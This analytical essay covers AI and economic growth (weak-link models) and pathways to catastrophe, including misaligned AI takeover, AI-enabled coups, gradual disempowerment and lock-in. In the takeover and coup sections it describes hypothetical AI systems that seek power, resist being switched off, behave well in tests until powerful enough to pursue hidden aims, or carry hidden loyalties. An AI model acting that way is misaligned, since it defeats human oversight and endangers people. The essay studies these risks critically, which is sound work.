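Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider perfect automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. That would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by a little under 20% if σ is 0.3. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the effect is even smaller in the published version of Jones's essay, where replacing half of all inputs raises output by only 19%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2.

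These numbers are small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody who loses a task to a machine takes up another one. The last column of the table shows the opposite extreme, an economy that uses only labour and in which everyone moves to the remaining tasks without losing skill. A real economy would fall somewhere between the two, since a displaced accountant could become an electrician, but only after training.

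The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and other estimates of up to 0.7. In their model, σ must be lower than that elasticity. They also note that the share of business income going to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share would have risen as it got cheaper, because businesses would have bought so much more of it.

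### Automation one task at a time

In the full model, either people or machines can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. When a company switches a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

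These figures depend on how quickly automation has spread, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one over the decades. The answers imply that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

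To project the future, they add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume that people get 0.5% better at each task every year, investment takes a fixed 20% of output, research also takes a fixed share, and ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy as a whole. In the slower of two cases, automation continues roughly as it has in American business. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

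Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary, and the numbers have changed from one version to the next:

| Version (2026) | Slower case: output per person compared with a constant-growth trend | Faster case: growth rate in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January slides, σ = 0.5 | 4% higher in 2040, 19% higher in 2060 | No such case |
| Jones and Tonetti, March draft, σ = 0.3 | 3% higher in 2040, 13% higher in 2060 | 9.6% |
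| Jones, May slides | 4% higher in 2040, 15% higher in 2060 | 13.0% |

Growth in the faster case is still very rapid. An economy growing at 13% a year doubles in less than six years, and in the May version output per person in 2040 is more than three times what the old trend would have given. But that simulation starts around 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the actual rate, so it departs from the historical record before AI could have had much effect. It is better read as an illustration of what very rapid automation would do than as a forecast for 2040.

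The slower case is less reliable about the distant future than about the next few decades. Between January and March, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ and recalibrated the rest of their model to match. This changed output in 2060 only modestly, but long-run growth now levelled off at 19% a year, whereas in the January version it became infinite after about 178 years. Whether the modelled economy ever reaches a singularity therefore depends on σ, which economists can measure only roughly.

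### How fast would automation have to be?

Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist could have built this model ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every kind of machine at once, so researchers cannot concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, although companies would have a strong incentive to pay them to. The model also gives better AI no special power to speed up AI research. Coey suggests correcting both omissions, and asks whether past returns to research would still hold once AI helps scientists search earlier work and choose experiments. Other possible additions are "digital workers", whose number could grow much faster than the human population, and tasks that people and machines do together.

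The proposal to direct research at weak links is the most damaging to Jones and Tonetti's conclusion, because it makes the scarcest tasks the most likely to be automated. Digital workers would matter less, since even a billion of them would not help run a kindergarten unless they could do something in the classroom. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, but Davidson and colleagues' model of a network of research sectors is close to one of those suggested, and in that model fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks.

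Jones and Tonetti's own equations give a sense of how fast that might have to be. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain, which strengthens the weak links. If the division of income between capital and labour is stable, output per person grows at roughly

0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)

where *x* is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ = 0.3 and the historical rate of 1.7%, growth is about 3%, or somewhat less after a small correction for other changes in productivity. For growth of 30%, *x* would have to be about 21%, some twelve times the historical rate. Machines would then take over half of the remaining tasks in a little over three years, compared with about 40 years at the old pace.

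Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early (between 2017 and 2023) to show the effect. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate deal. McCluskey expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and general-purpose robots to arrive around the same time.

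Jones's slow growth doesn't seem to come almost entirely from the low elasticity, as McCluskey claims. Under the formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the contribution of automation by 40%, whereas McCluskey's timetable requires *x* to rise more than tenfold. But he is right that σ would stop mattering in the usual way once people were no longer the weak links, and an elasticity estimated from machines that needed human partners is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that don't.

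His forecast relies on robotics progressing as fast as software. His main evidence for rapid progress is the rise in METR's time horizons, and he extends that pattern to physical work. It may not hold even for intellectual work without checkable answers. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless cars. Even a robot that could do everything would have to be manufactured in huge numbers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that once machines have replaced human labour, the limit on growth is how fast factories, mines and equipment can reproduce themselves. The economy would still have a weak link, but it might allow much faster growth than human labour does.

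### Institutions as weak links

Some steps are slow because of how people have organised them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, and call AI a transformative technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had used the milder label "normal" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though it covered inventions as important as electricity.

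Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take the technology's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. The missing quadrant is the one where people take both seriously. Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, as well as people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

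Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulation. Governments can ease or worsen this kind of weak link without inventing anything, unlike the ones in Jones and Tonetti's model.

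It is harder to say how long institutions could hold back a very capable AI. A hospital that refuses to reorganise can delay change for its own patients, but if a rival hospital or another country gets much better results, the pressure to copy it will grow. Institutions could slow the whole world indefinitely only if almost all of them resisted that pressure. Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how long the adjustment would take, so their position is compatible with a transformation over fifteen years or over sixty.

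They also doubt that AI is close to automating its own research, though they take the possibility seriously. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, choosing worthwhile questions could be a weak link in AI research itself, which would slow the arrival of superintelligence as well as its effects.

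### A later date or a different destination?

Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the distant future. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always have to do some fixed set of tasks, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people get better at them, which is 0.5% a year in the model. In the third case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth may or may not explode. In the slower case of their March draft, the three futures look the same for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from the coming decades' statistics which one was under way.

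A weak link changes the long-run outcome only if it is permanent. It might be a task that no machine can do, or one that people insist on having other people do, such as professional sport. Land and natural resources could also be permanent limits, as Jones acknowledges. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds this kind of objection relatively weak, because output could rise enormously before the remaining tasks held it back. It estimates the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI comes close to automating everything. The size of the one-off gain depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines take over 95% of the economy and nobody changes jobs, output rises 20-fold with σ = 0.5 but less than fourfold with σ = 0.3.

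Weak links are good evidence about when incomes will rise, though, but much poorer evidence about whether humanity will stay roughly as it is. Bostrom's typology sorts futures by technology, and in the scenario with permanent weak links, machines keep improving without limit at everything they do. Such a society might have cured ageing and built superintelligence while its measured growth was only 0.5%, because people spent most of their money on land and live football. It would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition and would face whatever dangers superintelligence brings.

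### Slow benefits and fast harms

A single weak link can break a whole chain, as in 1986, when the failure of a cheap rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, since someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had transformed the economy. The newsletter Future Economist explains that most of the benefits require automating the whole chain, while limited use can cause harm.

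The equation for σ = 0.5 shows the asymmetry. Take a task with a 5% share of costs. Infinite productivity at that task would raise total output by 5%. If an attack cut the task's output by 90%, 1/*Y* would be 0.95 + 0.05/0.1, or 1.45, and total output would fall by 31%. A short interruption would probably do less damage than this, because real economies have spare capacity and can improvise.

But attackers have weak links too. Even with a brilliant design, someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for attacks carried out entirely on computers.

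Jones thinks the danger justifies heavy spending now. American economists commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of national output a year, even without counting any benefit to future generations. Jones notes that the calculation leaves out how much risk the money would remove.

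A slow economic transformation would leave more years for such work. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that a 75-year delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk. But the same delay could mean 75 years of living with dangerous AI. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 0.2%, the total risk would be about 2% over ten years and 14% over 75. The longer period would be safer only if people used the time to cut the average yearly risk to less than about a seventh of its original level.

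Whether a delay helps also depends on which parts of the economy are slow. A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the growth of AI's abilities, giving researchers more time to study each system before a more dangerous one arrived. But slow clinical trials and construction could postpone cures and cheap housing while AI's abilities kept growing.

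## How could the transition end in catastrophe?

Whether a longer transition would be safer also depends on what could go wrong during it. Writers mainly discuss four possibilities. AI systems with the wrong aims could take control, a small group of people could use AI to seize power, someone could cause mass destruction with a technology that AI made available, or people could slowly lose influence as the economy and the state stopped depending on them.

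*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts these risks by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or irreparably damages humanity's potential. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger might be a shock that a healthier society would have survived.

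A takeover, a coup and an engineered pandemic are decisive catastrophes, because a single event causes most of the damage. The slow loss of influence is closer to an accumulative catastrophe, though it could happen without a final collapse. The two kinds can also combine. For example, a government that had lost its citizens' trust would find it harder to resist a coup or contain a pandemic.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

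An AI system is misaligned if it has aims that its developers did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in detail that such systems could take over. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power. His argument covers the years up to 2070, and he gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

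| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
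| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

We might expect such systems to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and money, computing power or extra copies of itself would often be useful. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, which leaves contamination that is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

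The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks and use them in their own research. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other premises unchanged raises the combined probability to about 10%. The pathway now depends most on the premise about alignment. If developers could reliably tell a safe system from a dangerous one before deploying it, the later steps would be very unlikely.

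They can't yet do this reliably, because they select AI systems by behaviour and do not directly control or understand the systems' aims. A system might behave well in tests because its aims are good, or because good behaviour gets it deployed. Carlsmith points out that the second explanation requires quite specific conditions. The system must care about what happens after the test, stand to gain from deployment, and deceive people who are looking for deception. He thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. But he expects some developers to deploy systems they have doubts about, because a competitor might do so first.

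In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training produces aims only loosely related to what developers reward. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced a species that enjoys sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with similarly unexpected aims would, in their view, have no reason to keep people alive, and would probably kill them while taking over the resources they depend on. They also think humanity will get only one real attempt. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence by international agreement.

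They disagree with Carlsmith about whether people would correct their mistakes, as well as about alignment. Even if his first two premises and the alignment premise were certain, his remaining figures would give a risk of only about 25%. The risk comes close to certainty only if people also fail to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert governments and companies before the damage reached $1 trillion. He also notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so much more would have to go wrong before humanity lost control altogether.

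The example of sweeteners shows that a training process can produce aims nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that developers will fail to notice or correct those aims, because evolution could not inspect its results and change course. The argument about having only one attempt is stronger. A system with long-term aims might have good reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to achieve them. If so, a record of safe behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do later. That is a serious objection to relying on tests of weaker systems, but it doesn't justify near-certainty of extinction.

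Yudkowsky has also criticised multiplying many probabilities. People are reluctant to put any single step at 95%, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 70% give 12%. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to his original numbers by then. When he put low and high estimates into the full argument, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

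In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the long run after a takeover, humans are extinct and machines use the Earth, and perhaps much of space, for their own purposes. Carlsmith's argument requires only that people lose control permanently. They might survive as chimpanzees do now, with their fate depending mostly on a more capable species.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Older versions of the takeover argument often rest on two claims. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even one as pointless as counting grains of sand. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both claims but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each, so no conclusion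 follows from combining them.

The claim about control uses "intelligence" to mean human-like general intelligence, only much more of it, while the orthogonality thesis uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a being with far greater general intelligence couldn't do the same, so it might well abandon a goal such as counting sand. A purely instrumental intelligence would never question its goal, but they doubt that it could escape human control, since a program can play superhuman chess without any knowledge of the world beyond the board.

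The chess example is less persuasive now that AI agents write software, operate computers and help with research. But the ability to reflect on a goal does not determine what a mind will conclude. People revise their goals in light of other things they care about, such as fairness or other people's pain. An AI that cared about neither could reflect for a long time and keep its original aims. Carlsmith gives the example of a machine built to lose at chess, which would not come to see winning as objectively right if it were made more intelligent.

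The objection does expose a weakness in the older argument. Just because a superintelligence could have a dangerous goal doesn't mean it is likely to have one. Carlsmith's version largely avoids this problem because it defines AI systems by what they can do and treats the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise with its own probability.

### Seizure of power by a small group

If developers solved alignment and AI systems did exactly what their owners told them, there would be no danger of AI takeover, but whoever controlled the systems would have a very obedient workforce.

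Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Past coups needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and many of them could refuse. Once AI surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, a leader could obtain AI that is loyal to him personally, use it to replace the people whose cooperation he would otherwise need, and take control before anyone can organise resistance.

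The leader could get that loyalty openly, by ordering AI systems to obey him and not the law, or secretly, if a company had built systems with hidden loyalties that security tests failed to find. The newsletter version, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, identifies the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. It also warns that a few people might have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. That is more likely if AI research speeds itself up. If a company's software doubled in quality every two months and its nearest rival was six months behind, its software would be eight times as good as the rival's.

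This pathway depends most on replacing people with machines. As long as a ruler needs human soldiers, engineers and tax collectors, some of them can refuse to cooperate. A country with excellent AI but few military robots would keep much of this protection, although someone who controlled communications and weapons might not need to replace everyone. Governments could also refuse to deploy military AI that follows one person's orders and give several institutions access to equally capable systems.

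A coup could turn into a takeover by AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that anyone attempting one would have to trust AI to seize power for them and would have few humans to keep it under control. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves.

If the ruler did stay in control, the result would be an autocracy, which advanced surveillance and enforcement might make permanent. Its people could be rich or miserable. The autocracy would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted and closed off most of what humanity could have achieved.

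### Destruction by new technologies

AI could also help people make weapons they couldn't have made before, such as engineered pathogens. An attacker would still have to produce and release the weapon, and the attack would have to spread faster than anyone could contain it. Weak links could slow economic growth more than they slow an attack, so the danger might come well before most of the benefits.

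The risk of such an attack depends heavily on how many people could carry one out. Suppose that 10,000 people could each make a civilisation-ending pathogen, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. If AI increased the number of capable people to a million, the chance would be 63% in a single year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every attempt succeeds, but the example shows why a technology could be too dangerous to make widely available even if almost nobody would misuse it.

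This pathway depends most on defences failing almost everywhere. AI could also help to detect outbreaks, design vaccines and repair software, and isolated groups might escape a pandemic altogether. Killing most people is therefore much easier than killing everyone, and the most likely long-run result of a successful attack is a collapse with survivors. Whether they would recover is uncertain. Baum and colleagues estimated that a society that had lost industry but kept farming would have a roughly even chance of regaining industry. By that estimate, about half of the collapses that left survivors in this state would be existential catastrophes.

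### Gradual disempowerment

The fourth pathway requires neither malicious actors nor a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, but also because these institutions depend on human work and thought. In their view, this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

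In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers have received about 60% of output for more than a century, so people shape the economy both as workers and as customers. If AI replaced their labour, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those people want. Companies that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to competitors that didn't. Workers would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make replacing them even more attractive.

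Governments would also need their citizens less. They have educated people and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines for defence would lose those incentives. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but an ideology that AI systems could sustain and spread could survive even if those communities did not.

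These changes could reinforce one another. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money lobbying against limits on automation and persuading the public to accept automation. Stronger political support would make the company richer still.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking part of the world. If human incomes grew by 3% a year while the whole economy grew by 30%, after 20 years people would be about 80% richer, but their share of total income would have fallen by 99%. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simple route to this outcome,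 in which capable AI spreads widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. Because no single system causes the harm, the remedy would mostly be to change how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

This risk depends on whether property and political rights would still protect people whose work had lost its value. Pensioners and shareholders already live on income from other people's labour. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to run hospitals and defend the country. Several other oil-rich states are autocracies. These examples are weak evidence of how a state would treat its citizens if it needed almost none of them.

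Weak links would probably delay this pathway more than the others. People who do essential jobs that no machine can do still earn a wage and can withhold their labor. If such jobs last for decades, people will have that long to establish other protections.

In the long run, people could survive without being in control, in anything from comfort to misery, or go extinct if they could no longer get what they needed to live.

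### Would people notice, and could they recover?

An obvious objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would see it happening and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) builds on this objection to argue that the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process down, and that they show a society moving towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies have strikes, political movements and wars. People also respond to what they expect to happen, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

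Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem may not be enough. Any country or company that held back would be at a disadvantage, and those that didn't could use their growing wealth to weaken the opposition. History gives some support to both sides. Public opposition has stopped nuclear power in several countries, but others have continued to build reactors. National resistance can preserve a different way of life for a while, but it can't prevent a global change if the countries that resist become poor and weak.

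Jedlička is right that a smooth loss of human power is only one possible course, and probably not the most likely. But he also suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity", and that the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions as well as from the AI itself. Resistance could preserve human control, but it could also lead to a conflict that makes a coup or a war more likely.

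Noticing the danger would help less if AI systems or a group of people made a decisive bid for power. Misaligned systems might hide their aims, and a group planning a coup would hide its preparations. By the time the danger became obvious, the people best placed to respond might already have lost control of the weapons and computers they needed.

Disempowerment might also not be permanent. Every empire so far has ended, and AI systems could make mistakes or fight one another. Carlsmith also considers whether people might compromise and share power with misaligned systems. He doubts that this would be stable, since a system with long-term aims would have a reason and the opportunity to keep increasing its power.

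Past regimes also depended on human workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat people and still survive. An order run by machines would not depend on people in this way. If it collapsed, other machines might replace it. People could recover only if the collapse left them able to take over. This is quite plausible early in a gradual process, while people still own property and understand how things work, but much less plausible after machines have done everything for several generations.

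Some people also deny that losing control would necessarily be a catastrophe, since the machines might create a good world or have lives that matter morally. Carlsmith gives a 5% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe. He thinks humans should decide whether to share power while they still can, but doesn't claim they should always keep it.

### How likely is catastrophe?

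The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next century at one in six, and attributed most of it to AI. His figure already allows for the efforts people are likely to make to reduce the danger. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks and also found considerable concern.

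The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a more careful exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute paid specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events over a few months or years, to make forecasts and persuade one another. After months of discussion, the two groups disagreed almost as much as before.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed several thousand AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on threats to humanity's existence, and the way it framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the survey asked about catastrophic outcomes with four different wordings and got similar answers. That is a good reply to the complaint about framing, but the respondents could still have been guessing.

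The newest estimate below comes from a February 2026 survey answered by 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk. The survey and tournament figures are medians.

| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference participants | 2008 | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 19% |
| Oxford conference participants | 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 through superintelligent AI | 5% |
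| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century, any cause | 1 in 6 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century from unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Carlsmith | 2021, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament's specialists | 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 through AI | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 through AI | 0.38% |
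| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or a similar outcome from AI | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Existential-risk summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% |

Some of the variation comes from differences between the questions. A permanent autocracy could count as an existential catastrophe in Ord's estimate, but not as extinction in the tournament. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a later poll, notes that the Oxford question about AI covered only extinction by 2100 caused by superintelligence. He doubts that this narrower scope explains why the Oxford answers were so much lower than those in the later poll.

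Selection also affects these estimates, because people who attend a summit on existential risk have usually decided already that the danger is serious. Superforecasters don't have that bias, but their records come from questions that resolve much sooner, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Even for the same event and date, the tournament's specialists gave a probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The gap reflects disagreement about how powerful AI will become and how well people will respond.

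Other recent surveys ask about concerns rather than probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when more than 4,000 researchers were asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% gave priority to existential risk. This is consistent with the 5% figure from AI Impacts, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harm that seems almost certain. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts that identified AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. This lends some support to concern about attacks, but severe damage to a sector would fall far short of ending civilisation.

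The risk from existing models is easier to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low in July 2026. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was low, but attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is more an evaluation of the company's argument than an independent test of its models.

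In Carlsmith's terms, their reassurance comes from what the models couldn't yet do, not from evidence that developers had solved alignment, and it may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

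## Could a good future be made to last?

Avoiding catastrophe would leave open how good the resulting world would be and how long it would last. These are separate questions, because a good social order could collapse within a century and a terrible one could last for a million years.

History gives little reason to expect any order to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire after about a century. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one and built monuments with "Forever" in their names. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

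Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove the causes of such failures. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They think an institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years.

By their definition, lock-in happens when uncertainty about how a feature of society will turn out in the long run falls sharply. Change doesn't have to be impossible, so lock-in can involve rulers who could change their policy but almost certainly never will.

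### Removing the causes of change

Past regimes have fallen because of foreign invasion, the death of their leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion. Lasting stability would require removing all of these causes, since removing only one would achieve little. Anders Sandberg has calculated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power for only about four more years, presumably because something else would bring him down.

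An institution would first need an exact record of its goals. Writing is a poor way to keep one. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. A digital mind could answer such questions. It might be a detailed simulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

Computers can copy such a mind exactly and repair random damage by comparing copies. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The same method works for calculations. The number of copies needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a trillion steps to a trillion trillion would roughly double the number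 of copies.

A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep backups, and the means to rebuild itself, in many places. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could end it. Ord put the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which implies an average wait of a million years before such a catastrophe. Machines should last longer than people would, because they don't catch diseases and, with nuclear power, could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

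A working AI's goals can change even if it was copied perfectly, because it has to keep learning and its goals may not be cleanly separate from the rest of what it knows. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose checking it against the original. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and compare their verdicts. If the verdict depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments, the institution would know that something other than its goals was affecting the result. It could also frequently reset its working systems to a tested state.

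*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how such a system could enforce a constitution. The constitution's founders would train an AI to understand and aim to enforce it. They would design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, refer disputes to that AI, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. They would store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reactivate the original to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way without forming a world government.

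Finnveden and colleagues also consider assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost roughly $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of 2022 output. They suspect much less surveillance would be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

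Rulers wouldn't need all these tools on the first day. MacAskill imagines a government that can secure itself for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 95% chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 42% chance of surviving 17 of them, a total of 1.3 million years. Without the doubling, 17 periods would last 170 years.

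Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and defending the institution are solid, but they are less sure that the institution could keep its goals from drifting. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve that by stopping all change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims are about whether such stability is feasible, not how likely it is to happen. Someone would have to solve alignment first, and most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up the institution.

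### Early shares of space

A distribution of power could also persist without any world institution. MacAskill argues that if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, a condition international relations scholars call defence dominance, whoever first held a system could keep it indefinitely. The first owners might be the earliest to arrive, the highest bidders at an auction, or everyone alive at the time in equal shares. Later trade could change the distribution, but the result would still depend heavily on the initial allocation.

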